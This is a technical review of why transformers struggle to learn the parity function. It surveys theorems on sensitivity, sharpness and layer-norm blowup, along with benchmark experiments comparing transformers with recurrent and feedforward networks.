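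Attention is well suited to selecting a few positions. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, built a one-layer transformer with k heads. It encodes positions as points on a circle, and each head has a trainable direction that determines which position it reads. A feedforward layer with fixed weights then computes the parity of the k bits the heads return. Their theorem states that gradient descent turns these directions towards the relevant positions. The network has 18k + 2 parameters, whereas a feedforward network needs at least n, because it needs a connection to every bit that might matter.

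They also considered training only the feedforward layer, with the attention heads frozen. Some position gets little attention from any of the m heads on almost all strings, so flipping its bit hardly changes the output. The loss therefore stays near its chance value of 1 unless m² times the size of the feedforward weights grows in proportion to n. With four heads, 1,000 bits and weights of size 1, their bound puts the loss above 0.84.

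The positive theorem assumes that the feedforward layer starts with the correct weights for computing parity, so training only has to find the positions. Training also uses all 2ⁿ strings at every step, and the guaranteed rate of progress shrinks like 1/2ⁿ. The theorem therefore shows that few parameters are enough, but not that learning is fast.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared feedforward networks and transformers on noisy k-parity, with half of the bits relevant. The feedforward networks had three layers. The transformers had three blocks and about 35 times as many parameters. Both trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256, with at least five runs per setting. Without noise, the feedforward network reliably learned parity on 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples and on 22-bit strings from 80,000.

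The transformer also learned 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but with 80,000 its test accuracy fell to 74%. When every batch contained new examples, its accuracy stayed at chance for 12 bits or more. The next table gives its accuracy on strings of 18 bits, nine of them relevant. In the last column, the number of steps grows from 3,000 to 300,000, in proportion to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
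|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not tested | not tested | 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer only memorised the training set. With 80,000, it had not fitted even the training set after 10,000 steps, but training for longer fixed this. It then learned parity on strings of up to 20 bits from 240,000 examples. Paren suggests that more varied data may weaken the gradient signal relative to its noise, but did not test this.

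Paren added noise by making the labels match the parity only 60% to 90% of the time. Transformers lost less accuracy than feedforward networks as the noise increased, but more as the strings got longer. The feedforward networks often memorised the wrong labels.

The experiments did not show the parameter saving that Han and Ghoshdastidar's theorem might suggest. With fresh examples in every batch, a feedforward network with about 2,000 parameters learned strings of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with eight. The saving comes from replacing n with k, which matters when n is much larger than k, but here n was only twice k. Paren also used different learning rates and regularisation for the two architectures and did not intend a like-for-like comparison.

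## Why training misses the solutions: sharp minima and small regions of parameter space

Training does not find the exact solution for PARITY that Chiang and Cholak wrote down. To see why, they took that network, with layer norm and ε = 0, and varied a single weight, which multiplies the 1s when the first layer computes k/n. At the correct value of 1, the accuracy is perfect and the cross-entropy is 0. As the weight moves away from 1, the cross-entropy oscillates so rapidly that gradient descent could hardly recover the solution even from a small error.

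The construction explains the swings. The network marks position k, where k is the number of 1s, and then reads whether that position is odd or even. If the weight is w instead of 1, the mark lands at about wk. When wk falls between two positions, the mark splits between them and the larger share decides the answer. Almost all random strings of 1,000 bits have between 450 and 550 1s, so their answers flip at nearly the same values of w.

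| Weight w | Mark for a string with 500 1s | Accuracy on random 1,000-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 500 | 100% |
| 1.001 | halfway between 500 and 501 | about 50% |
| 1.002 | position 501 | about 0% |
| 1.003 | halfway between 501 and 502 | about 50% |
| 1.004 | position 502 | about 100% |

For a 10-bit string with five 1s, the weight can be almost 10% too large before the answer changes. For a 1,000-bit string, half of them 1s, the tolerance is about 0.1%. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the string.

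With ε = 0, the loss also has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. The last layer norm gives every logit the same magnitude, so the loss on a given string changes only when the answer flips.

This test covers one weight of one hand-built network, and other solutions might tolerate errors better. Hahn and Rofin prove that, under fairly general conditions, every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function becomes fragile as the strings get longer.

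### Large weights or a large blowup

When ε is 0, the 1/n bound no longer applies, so Hahn and Rofin measure how much layer norm enlarges differences. For a given input string, they take each layer's largest scaling factor, 1/√(variance + ε), across all positions and add 1 for technical reasons. The product of these numbers over all layers is the network's blowup on that string.

Chiang and Cholak's third layer produces a vector whose entries are s, −s and 16 zeros, where s is the logit. The standard deviation of these entries is s/3, so layer norm multiplies the vector by 3/s. If the network uses layer norm only there, this factor is about 20,000 at n = 100 and 2 million at n = 1,000.

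Hahn and Rofin's Corollary 5 states that a sensitive function requires a large blowup or large weights:

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ as(n)/√(n log n) − H/n

Here as(n) is the function's average sensitivity at length n, and H is the number of heads. C depends on the size of the weights and positional encodings, but not on the length as long as the weights and encodings stay bounded. The table gives the main term, as(n)/√(n log n), for three functions.

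| Function | Average sensitivity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | 4.7 | 33 | 269 |
| MAJORITY | about 0.8√n | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.047 | 0.0033 | 0.00027 |

Only PARITY has a value that grows with string length, so a transformer with fixed weights needs a larger blowup to compute it on longer strings.

The proof follows the effect of a flipped bit through the network:

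1. In the first layer, take one head at one position, flip each bit of the string in turn and add up all the resulting changes in the attention weights. For all but a share H/n² of strings, the total is at most 136 log n + 10, however large the attention scores are.
2. Each later layer multiplies the changes by at most a constant, which is part of C, and by the layer norm factors for the original and the flipped string.
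3. Sensitivity adds up squared changes in the output. Converting the sum of changes into a sum of squares, and averaging over the flipped strings, gives the factor √(n log n).

The total in step 1 can never exceed 2n, because attention weights sum to 1 before and after each flip. The constants in the bound 136 log n + 10 are large, so for inputs shorter than about 400 bits it exceeds 2n and adds no restriction.

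MAJORITY is a borderline case. On a balanced string, about half of all bit flips change the answer, so the blowup on that string or its neighbours has to grow roughly like the fourth root of n. But balanced strings make up only about 8% of strings at n = 100 and 0.8% at n = 10,000, so the average blowup over all strings can stay bounded.

### How a small random change ruins the function

A large blowup makes a network's output sensitive to changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin measure this sensitivity by the sharpness S(ρ, n). They move all the weights a total distance ρ in a random direction and average the squared change in the output over all directions and all strings of length n. They leave out the positional encodings, whose number depends on n.

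Their Theorem 6 covers networks whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and whose vectors have more than 12 entries per layer of depth. Most transformers easily meet the second condition. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries, and the condition requires only 384. The theorem states that

lim (ρ → 0) lim inf (n → ∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf (n → ∞) as(n)/(2n) − a small term,

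where the small term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. If the outputs are exactly −1 and 1, the bound improves to as(n)/n.

For PARITY, as(n)/n is 1, so the sharpness is at least about 1 for wide networks. This is large, since a network that always outputs 0 also has an average squared error of 1. For MAJORITY, as(n)/n is about 0.8/√n, and for FIRST it is 1/n. Both go to zero as n grows, so the theorem's lower bound doesn't imply sharp minima for these functions.

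The order of the two limits matters. The strings grow while the size of the change stays fixed, and only then does the change shrink. So a change of any size, however tiny, ruins the network on strings beyond some length. This does not imply that a tiny change ruins the network at a given length, such as 30 bits.

The proof focuses on the bias, a vector of weights that the network adds at every position just before layer norm. Layer norm multiplies its input by a large factor only if the input has almost no variance. In Chiang and Cholak's network at n = 100, the input contains s = 0.00015 and its negative. A random shift of about 0.01 in each entry is much larger than s, so layer norm returns approximately the direction of the shift, which is the same for every string. The factor would stay large only if the shift happened to leave almost no variance across the vector's many dimensions,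 which is extremely unlikely.

After a typical change to its parameters, a network with L layers and vectors of width d therefore has a sensitivity of at most about n^(1/2 + 6L/d), ignoring constants and logarithms. With two layers and a width of 128, this is n^0.59, or about 240 for strings of 10,000 bits, while computing PARITY requires a sensitivity of 10,000.

It remains to show that a network with low sensitivity must disagree with PARITY. Any function of n bits, written as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of products of bits. The majority of three bits, for example, is

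½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function's average sensitivity is the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its product. For the majority of three bits, this is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. PARITY is the single product of all n bits, with coefficient 1, so its average sensitivity is n. A function whose average sensitivity is far below n can have only small coefficients on products of nearly all bits, so it cannot be close to PARITY on average.

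Scaling the first layer's attention scores by log n does not avoid this result, because C does not depend on those scores. The theorem assumes layer norm, so it does not apply to the three-layer and four-layer networks by Kozachinskiy and co-authors, which have no layer norm.

### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin then measured sharpness in transformers that had learned their task. Each network had two layers, two heads and vectors of width 128, and trained on strings of one fixed length between 4 and 30 bits. For each function and length, they trained networks from ten random starts for 10,000 steps, with 1,024 random strings per step. They discarded every run whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights of the remaining networks and measured how much the outputs changed.

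| Function | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| MEAN (the average of the bits) | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

The sharpness rose about 28 times as fast for PARITY as for MAJORITY and barely changed for FIRST and MEAN. At about 30 bits, the PARITY networks had already reached the value of 1 that the theorem predicts only for very long strings. When Hahn and Rofin trained much smaller networks on longer strings, sharpness increased for MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity also grows, but not noticeably for FIRST or MEAN. They could not feasibly train comparable networks on PARITY at those lengths.

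In another experiment, they varied the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, to get networks with different weights and blowups. For every function, networks with smaller weights had a larger blowup, as Corollary 5 suggests for PARITY. At five bits, PARITY looked like the other functions. At 10, 15 and 20 bits, networks for PARITY needed larger weights than networks for the other functions to get the same blowup.

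They also tracked training on PARITY at 25 bits, averaging over 39 runs that converged. Sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, and the blowup rose slightly but abruptly. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the blowup grew exponentially. Sharpness came back down but levelled off well above the values for less sensitive functions, even after 100,000 steps.

Hahn and Rofin kept only the runs that converged, so these experiments describe the solutions that training found, not how often it found one. The jump also does not show that sharpness caused the delay. Before the loss fell, the networks were not computing parity, and a network with low sensitivity can be flat. Any network should become sharper when it starts to compute parity.

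Training worked here even though each run used at most about 10 million of the 33.6 million possible 25-bit strings, so the networks must have answered many new strings correctly.

### The bias towards low sensitivity

The same reasoning suggests that transformers are biased toward functions with low sensitivity. If a random change to the weights almost always destroys high sensitivity, then highly sensitive networks can fill only a small part of weight space, and a random initialization will probably miss them. Bhattamishra and co-authors had already found that untrained transformers have lower average sensitivity than untrained recurrent networks.

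Hahn and Rofin tested whether this preference persists when the training data don't determine the function. They labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. A random labelling has an average sensitivity of about 5, since flipping any one of the ten bits changes the label about half the time. The trained networks filled in the missing labels with a function of lower average sensitivity, and the effect was stronger with fewer training strings. Hahn and Rofin then trained new networks on all 1,024 strings, using either the original labels or the ones the first networks had filled in. The networks trained on the filled-in labels were less sharp.

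Sharpness explains this preference only if training tends to find flat solutions. Some theory supports this, but Hahn and Rofin note that the link between sharpness and generalisation on real data is not straightforward.

### Almost every transformer ignores some strings' bits

Kövér and colleagues replace the average sensitivity with the sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings have each sensitivity. At length 5, all 32 strings have sensitivity 5 under PARITY and 1 under FIRST. Under MAJORITY, 12 strings have sensitivity 0 and 20 have sensitivity 3.

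Their main theorem concerns transformers with ε = 0, L layers and vectors of width D, whose weights come at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, such a network has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N. For each of these strings, no single flip changes the network's answer. As before, the network has to answer with a fixed margin ξ. PARITY has no strings of sensitivity 0 at any length, so almost every transformer fails to recognise it with a margin on long strings.

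The proof develops the idea behind Hahn and Rofin's theorem in four steps.

1. Take one string and one vector that is about to enter layer norm, and shift each of its D entries by a random amount between −ρ and ρ. The probability that the standard deviation ends up below η is at most (√D × η/ρ)^(D−1). Chiang and Cholak's network at n = 100 needs a standard deviation of about 0.00005 in a vector of 18 entries. With ρ = 0.02, the probability of getting one that small is below 10⁻³³.
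2. With high probability, the blowups on the original and the flipped string therefore multiply to at most a constant times N^ζ, for some ζ below 1. The effect of the flipped bit is diluted by 1/N, so the output changes by at most a constant times N^(ζ−1), which goes to zero. Once this is below 2ξ, the flip cannot change a confident "yes" into a confident "no".
3. The argument so far covers random changes around one setting of the weights. Kövér and colleagues cut the whole region of possible weights into small cubes and apply it to each cube.
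4. The probability that a network has too few strings of sensitivity 0 shrinks so fast with N that its sum over all lengths is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, such failures then happen at only finitely many lengths, with probability 1.

The settings that recognise PARITY with a margin at every length therefore have measure zero. They are like a line on a sheet of paper, which contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart thrown at random hits it with probability 0. Chiang and Cholak's network with ε = 0 is one of these settings.

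This bias comes from the transformer, not from sensitive functions being rare in general. Kövér and colleagues check this by comparing random transformers with a function that assigns a random answer to every string. In the random function, each of the 2^N strings has sensitivity 0 with probability 2^(−N), so on average there is one such string, and the probability that there is at least one is about 63%. For random transformers, that probability is 100% at large lengths, and there are many strings with sensitivity 0.

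Their experiments show an even stronger bias than the theorem requires. They built 500 random transformers with two to six layers for each of four common initialization methods and tested them on 100-bit strings. With all four methods, most strings had a sensitivity at or near 0. However, the networks used a small ε above zero, so the experiments did not test the theorem's case of ε = 0.

The networks, trained on 10,000 strings of 100 bits, learned the correct sensitivity profiles for FIRST and MAJORITY but not for PARITY. Sparse parities, in which only 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the 100 bits matter, were also harder to learn than sparse majorities.

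The theorem does not exclude MAJORITY, because far too many of its strings have sensitivity 0 (about 84% at length 101). Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the parameter settings that recognise MAJORITY fill a region with positive volume, but they have not proved it.

### A guarantee that weakens as more bits matter

Both theorems above concern transformers with layer norm. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, study networks without it and ask when flat solutions exist. They build a transformer for any function that is a weighted sum of ω parities, each over D bits, using two single-head attention layers with a feedforward layer between them.

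For each parity, a position in the first layer gives an attention weight of about 1/D to each of the D relevant bits, so the head returns the fraction of 1s among them. The feedforward layer uses 4(D + 1) hidden units to convert this fraction into "even" or "odd". The second attention layer then adds the parities with the right coefficients. As D grows, the feedforward layer must switch between "even" and "odd" more often over the same range from 0 to 1, which makes the output more sensitive to errors in the weights.

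Lintilhac and Shaikh measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. For their network, this trace is at most a constant times ωD³, regardless of the string length. If only three bits matter, the bound is small even for long strings. For PARITY, D equals n, so the bound grows like n³ and is a thousand times larger at 100 bits than at 10.

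They then use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's error on new data when one adds random noise to its weights. With noise of standard deviation σ and m training examples, their bound has two main terms. The first is proportional to σ² times the sharpness. The second grows with the size of the weights relative to σ and shrinks like 1/√m. More noise increases the first term and reduces the second, so one picks the σ that minimizes the total. For PARITY, a version of the bound grows exponentially with the string length if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out intermediate steps.

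The bound relies on the assumption that training finds a solution at least as flat, and with weights at least as small, as the hand-built one. Experiments support this for small D. On random functions with D from 1 to 5, the largest value at which Lintilhac and Shaikh could get training to converge, the trained networks had about 100 times lower sharpness and similarly smaller weights than the construction. Part of the bound also comes from measurements. For ten parities of two bits on 20-bit strings, this version is informative with 8,192 examples, whereas the fully proved version needs about 2 billion.

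Even with these assumptions, the result cannot show that PARITY is unlearnable, because it only gives an upper bound on the error. When the bound grows, success is no longer guaranteed, but training could still succeed.

### From fragile solutions to "unlearnable"

Kövér and colleagues describe PARITY and FIRST as provably unlearnable for long enough inputs. Proving this requires more than showing that the exact solutions have measure zero. Suppose a model predicts y = wx and the data follow y = x. Only w = 1 is exactly right, and a single point has measure zero. But gradient descent moves towards it from every starting point, because the loss slopes down towards w = 1. After enough steps w might be 1.001, which makes every prediction wrong by only 0.1%.

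In Chiang and Cholak's network, a weight of 1.001 gives wrong answers on half of all 1,000-bit strings. Unlike an approximate solution to the regression problem, which is useful at every input, an approximate solution to PARITY works only up to some length. Training always stops near a solution but practically never exactly on it. Hahn and Rofin conclude that even a minimum that works at every length would not be enough, since the slightest deviation from it leads to failure on sufficiently long strings.

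At a fixed length the conclusion is much weaker. There are only finitely many strings of up to 25 bits. If a network computes parity on all of them with some margin, and no vector entering layer norm has exactly zero variance, then its outputs change continuously with its weights, and a small enough change to the weights leaves every answer correct. The settings that work up to 25 bits can therefore fill a region with positive volume. Neither theorem gives the size of that region, and Hahn and Rofin's successful runs show that training can reach it.

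The formula in Kövér and colleagues' theorem also gives an idea of how long the strings must be for the theorem to hold. For a network with two layers and a width of 128, the lower bound is N^26.75 strings of sensitivity 0. At N = 100 that is more than 10⁵³, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The bound can hold only for strings of at least 206 bits, and the true threshold may be much higher and differ between networks.

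Like the 1/n bound, the theorem of Kövér and colleagues applies to FIRST exactly as it does to PARITY, so it cannot explain why PARITY is harder. Hahn and Rofin's theorem does separate the two functions, because the average sensitivity of FIRST stays at 1. They also found the same difference when they measured sharpness in trained networks.

The theorems also don't cover the path that training takes. Hahn and Rofin describe the landscape around a solution and say they prove nothing about how training moves through it. Kövér and colleagues study random weights, and argue that a randomly drawn network that fits the training data still has probability zero of recognising PARITY at every length. Some research suggests that gradient descent behaves much like drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit the data, but it is not the same procedure.

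Both theorems apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole string. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether a causal mask changes the limits.

Long strings don't explain every failure either. Altabaa and co-authors trained transformers that could not learn parity on eight bits, a length at which Hahn and Rofin's bounds give no meaningful constraint and a solution need not be very sharp. Feedforward networks with Gaussian starting weights, which have no attention or layer norm, also fail to learn the full parity. The proven obstacle for them is the tiny gradient at the start of training, far from any solution.

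## What trained transformers do on parity: the experiments

The theorems predict that transformers fail on long enough strings, but they do not specify how long for a network of ordinary size. Experiments with trained transformers give results that seem to conflict. Some transformers learn parity at 25 bits, others fail at eight, and in the standard benchmarks they score little better than guessing. Part of the confusion is that "difficulty" can mean two things. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) separates difficulty in fitting strings of the training lengths from difficulty on longer strings, and the published numbers make sense only with that distinction.

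### Short strings in training, long strings in testing

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on 27 languages, including PARITY. The networks had a causal mask, up to four layers and vectors of at most 32 entries, and they trained on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 bits. The task was next-symbol prediction, in which the network marks, after each symbol, every symbol that may legally come next, including an end-of-string marker. In PARITY a 0 or a 1 may always follow, but whether the string may end depends on the parity of the 1s so far. The network therefore has to give the running parity at every position, and a test string counts as correct only if every position is correct.

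The transformers got 68.7% of strings right at the training lengths and 0.0% at 51 to 100 bits. A string counts as right only if every running parity is right, so the usual 50% baseline for guessing doesn't apply. Guessing all the running parities of a 50-bit string succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so 68.7% is a fairly good score. The 0.0% is also less bad than it looks, because a network that was right at 95% of positions would still get only about 2% of 75-bit strings right.

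Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, scored only the answer at the end of the string. Their transformers had five layers, 64-dimensional vectors and no causal mask. The models trained for a million steps on fresh random strings of 1 to 40 bits and were tested on strings of 41 to 500 bits. There were 150 runs, covering five kinds of positional encoding, three learning rates and ten random starts. The best run scored 52.0%, and the mean over random starts was 50.4%. Delétang and colleagues report that a million steps gave near-optimal performance on the training lengths in all their tasks, so the 52.0% reflects a failure to generalize to longer strings.

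Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, objected that Delétang's group drew conclusions about classes of languages from networks that map strings to strings. Their benchmark, FLaRe, instead has networks accept or reject strings, in each of 18 languages. They trained transformers with a causal mask, five layers and about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500. On parity the mean accuracy was 56%. The best run reached 60%, in a separate set of 40 runs where they used validation strings of up to 80 bits to adjust the learning rate and decide when to stop training.

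The newest results come from Altabaa and colleagues, who trained 135 networks on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256 bits. The networks covered every combination of three sizes, nine positional encodings and five random starts.

| Study | Training lengths | Test lengths | Result on parity | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2020 | 2–50 | 51–100 | 0.0%, mean of the five best settings | about 0% |
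| Delétang and colleagues | 1–40 | 41–500 | 52.0%, best of 150 runs | 50% |
| Butoi and colleagues | 0–40 | 0–500 | 60%, best of 40 runs | 50% |
| Altabaa and colleagues | 8–32 | up to 256 | none of 135 networks stayed above 95% at every length | 50% |

In the three older studies, the best recurrent networks reached 100% accuracy on the same data, so the data were enough to learn the rule. The 2026 experiments tested many more positional encodings without overturning the earlier result, and showed that some transformers fail even at the lengths they trained on.

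### Scores above 50% that need no counting

A network that guesses on 5,010 test strings will nearly always score within 1.5 points of 50%, so the 56% and 60% in FLaRe are not luck. However, these scores do not necessarily reflect a rule that works on long strings.

One reason is that the test set includes the training lengths. Of its 501 possible lengths, 41 are 40 bits or shorter. A network that was perfect on those and guessed on the rest would score 54%.

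The sampling method provides another possible cue. To produce a string in the language, Butoi and colleagues walk through its automaton, choosing among the available actions with equal probability, and keep only walks of the desired length. PARITY's "even" state has two actions, reading a 0 or reading a 1. The "odd" state has a third, stopping. Each step from "odd" therefore has probability ⅓ instead of ½, so walks that spend a lot of time there are rarer.

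The effect can be calculated exactly for the two-state automaton. At every step between the first and the last, the walk is in "even" with probability 60%, independently of the other steps. A bit is 1 when the state changes, so the first bit is 1 in 40% of these strings, the last bit in 60%, and any bit in between in 48%. About half of the strings outside the language are uniformly random apart from their parity, so about half of their bits are 1s. A network that accepted a string whenever fewer than 49% of its bits were 1s would be right on about 58% of 500-bit strings and about 56% of strings over the whole test range.

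This calculation shows that an attention head could reach the reported mean by averaging the bits, without tracking parity, though it does not show that the trained networks used the cue.

### Modular counting or difficulty in general

If transformers failed only at modular counting, they would do well on all the lookalikes and poorly on all the other modular tasks. The benchmarks allow a rough check of this. In cycle navigation, the network reads a series of moves around a ring of five places (one step forward, one step back or stay) and has to work out where they end. In modular arithmetic, it evaluates an expression modulo 5. The table gives the mean accuracy on the test strings, with the best run in brackets.

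| Task | What it requires | Delétang and colleagues | Guessing | Butoi and colleagues (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | count modulo 2 | 50.4% (52.0%) | 50% | 56% (60%) |
| Cycle navigation | count modulo 5 | 33.9% (61.9%) | 20% | 84% (93%) |
| Modular arithmetic | calculate modulo 5 | 23.1% (24.2%) | 20% | 69% (88%) |
| EVEN PAIRS | compare two symbols | 67.7% (96.4%) | 50% | 99% (100%) |
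| FIRST | read one symbol | not tested | | 98% (100%) |
| MAJORITY | compare a fraction with ½ | not tested | | 97% (100%) |
| Reversing a string | store the whole string | 56.1% (62.3%) | 50% | 64% (87%) |
| Binary addition | pass on carries | 51.7% (54.3%) | 50% | 64% (88%) |

In the study by Delétang and colleagues, transformers did well on the three lookalikes and badly on all three modular tasks. But they also did badly on reversal and binary addition, which are not modular counting tasks. Low scores on long strings are therefore common, and we can learn little about parity from a low score alone.

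FLaRe's scores make counting modulo 5 look much easier than counting modulo 2 because of the strings the networks are supposed to reject. In cycle navigation, FLaRe's modulo 5 task, each valid string is a sequence of moves followed by a digit that correctly names the final place. Many of the invalid strings don't have this form, so a network can reject them without counting. The transformer and both recurrent networks all peaked at 93%, and they struggled with strings that had the right form but the wrong digit. Parity has no such shortcut, because every string of bits has the right form and flipping one bit turns an even string into an odd one.

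Delétang and colleagues looked inside a transformer that had partly learned cycle navigation. Its first layer gave equal weight to every occurrence of a move, so it computed the frequency of each move instead of the count. The network could separate the five answers at length 20, but on longer strings the clusters of internal vectors moved closer together, because one move changes a frequency by only 1/n in a string of length n. The 61.9% score also depended on the positional encoding, since networks of the same size with relative encodings scored 22.9%.

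The 2020 study covers more moduli. The results below are for whole strings with every position correct, so guessing gives about 0%.

| Language | Modular | Training lengths | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | yes | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | yes | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Number of 1s minus number of 0s divisible by 3 | yes | 88.8% | 0.0% |
| Even length | yes | 100% | 0.0% |
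| No three 0s in a row | no | 100% | 92.4% |
| Balanced brackets, at most two deep | no | 74.6% | 3.1% |

The transformers failed on longer strings for all four modular languages, but they also failed for the language of shallow brackets, which is star-free. At the training lengths, they did better at counting modulo 3 than modulo 2, so a larger modulus did not always mean a lower score. On the language of even-length strings, transformers with standard positional encodings did not generalize to longer strings. A network without residual connections that used the alternating term cos(iπ) as its positional encoding scored 100% at both the training lengths and the longer ones. The same encoding gave 0% on the language of strings whose length is a multiple of four.

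A better test varies the number of relevant bits independently of the string's length. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), each string contains k special tokens, and the network has to give the parity of the tokens right after them. Networks trained on strings with k of at most eight were almost perfect on strings of up to 500 tokens, as long as k stayed within the training range. When k went beyond that range, accuracy dropped quickly, even on strings of a familiar length.

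Altabaa and colleagues found the same contrast in their 2026 experiments. Small transformers learned the parity of a few fixed positions and generalized to longer strings, but they did not learn the parity of all positions. In another task, the input lists bits and several position numbers, and the network has to fetch the bits at those positions and combine them. Transformers failed whether the bits had to be combined with parity, AND, or OR, so fetching several bits was apparently hard enough to cause failure on its own.

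### How a transformer can fit 25 bits and fail at eight

Networks learned parity at 25 bits in Hahn and Rofin's experiments, and at up to 20 bits in the 2022 experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues. Each of these networks trained on strings of one fixed length and had to be right only at that length, so their success does not contradict the benchmark failures. None of them recognises PARITY in the formal sense, which requires correct answers at every length.

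A fixed length also makes the problem itself easier. At 25 bits, the fraction of 1s determines the parity, and a network can learn to switch its answer at 25 thresholds. If lengths vary, the fraction is not enough to determine the parity. The strings 10 and 1010 are both half 1s, but 10 has an odd number of 1s and 1010 has an even number. Twelve 1s in 25 bits and thirteen 1s in 27 bits give fractions only 0.0015 apart, with opposite parities. The network must therefore combine the fraction with the length, for instance by multiplying them to get the count.

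Fitting is possible with mixed lengths, as the 68.7% from 2020 shows, but mixing lengths may change which network does better. In the 2022 experiments, transformers did better than recurrent networks on sparse parities and majorities, but not on versions with varying length. The studies of the full parity differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of mixing lengths.

The remaining failure is the one Altabaa and colleagues found at a fixed length of eight bits. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, far fewer than the examples in their largest training set, so the network could have memorised the answer for each string without generalising, but it failed to do so.

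The likely reason is the training setup. For this experiment, Altabaa and colleagues used one architecture for all tasks, with four layers, vectors of 256 entries, a causal mask and rotary positional encodings, and tried five random starts. Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer networks in which every position sees the whole string, and analysed only the runs that succeeded. Bhattamishra and colleagues searched over one to six layers, several widths and learning rates from 0.1 to 0.000001, and reported the best accuracy.

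The positional encoding is one plausible cause. Rotary encodings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so position affects the attention scores but is not part of the vectors. The known constructions for parity compare a count with the position number inside a feedforward layer, so they need the position in the vector, and a network with rotary encodings would have to compute it first. But the experiments do not test this explanation, and a table of 256 entries does not require such a construction.

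### Larger networks, longer training and other objectives

Delétang and colleagues varied the number of layers and training steps to see whether scale would help. They used relative positional encodings and took the best result across ten random starts and three learning rates.

| Task | Training steps | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers | 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100,000 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
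| Parity | 10,000,000 | 52.0% | 50.5% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| EVEN PAIRS | 100,000 | 90.2% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| EVEN PAIRS | 10,000,000 | 97.5% | 89.7% | 89.5% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

They concluded that scaling has a hard limit, but the EVEN PAIRS results make this hard to accept for the deeper networks. A 20-layer network can compute anything a five-layer network can, since the extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. Yet the deep networks scored 50.1% on EVEN PAIRS, which five-layer networks nearly solve. Their training had therefore failed for reasons unrelated to parity, and their parity scores are no evidence of a limit. The five-layer results are more informative. A hundred times more training raised those networks' parity score by less than two points.

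In FLaRe, using larger networks also did not improve accuracy in most cases. The 2020 study instead tested transformers with no positional encodings, only a causal mask. They got 22.0% of the parity strings right at the training lengths, compared with 68.7% with encodings. Neither version got any of the longer strings right.

The training objective might matter more than size, because an ordinary recogniser gets one label per string, odd or even, while next-symbol prediction also supplies the running parity at every position. The string may end only where the parity is right, so a 40-bit string gives 41 such signals, one before the first bit and one after each bit.

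Butoi and colleagues tested whether hints about intermediate steps help by training on recognition alone, recognition plus next-symbol prediction, recognition plus language modelling (predicting the actual next symbol), and all three together. The extra objectives applied only to strings in the language. The 60% on parity is the best result from any of these four setups. Across all languages and architectures, no extra objective helped consistently, and recognition alone was most often the best choice. The lack of such hints therefore does not explain why transformers fail on parity in this benchmark.

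### Reading a negative result

A failed training run shows only that one combination of network, data and training method did not work. For example, a four-layer transformer may fail to learn parity even though Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved by construction that four layers are enough to compute it. But their construction relies on fast-growing positional encodings, which none of the usual training recipes provide.

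Results also depend on how many settings researchers try and which runs they report. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues tried about 162 combinations of settings for transformers and reported the mean of the five best. This guards against a single lucky run, but it would also hide a solution that only one combination finds. Delétang and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. They count a task as solved at 90%, so their transformers solved EVEN PAIRS with a best run of 96.4%, although the mean was only 67.7%. The choice hardly matters for parity, where their best run and mean are less than two points apart.

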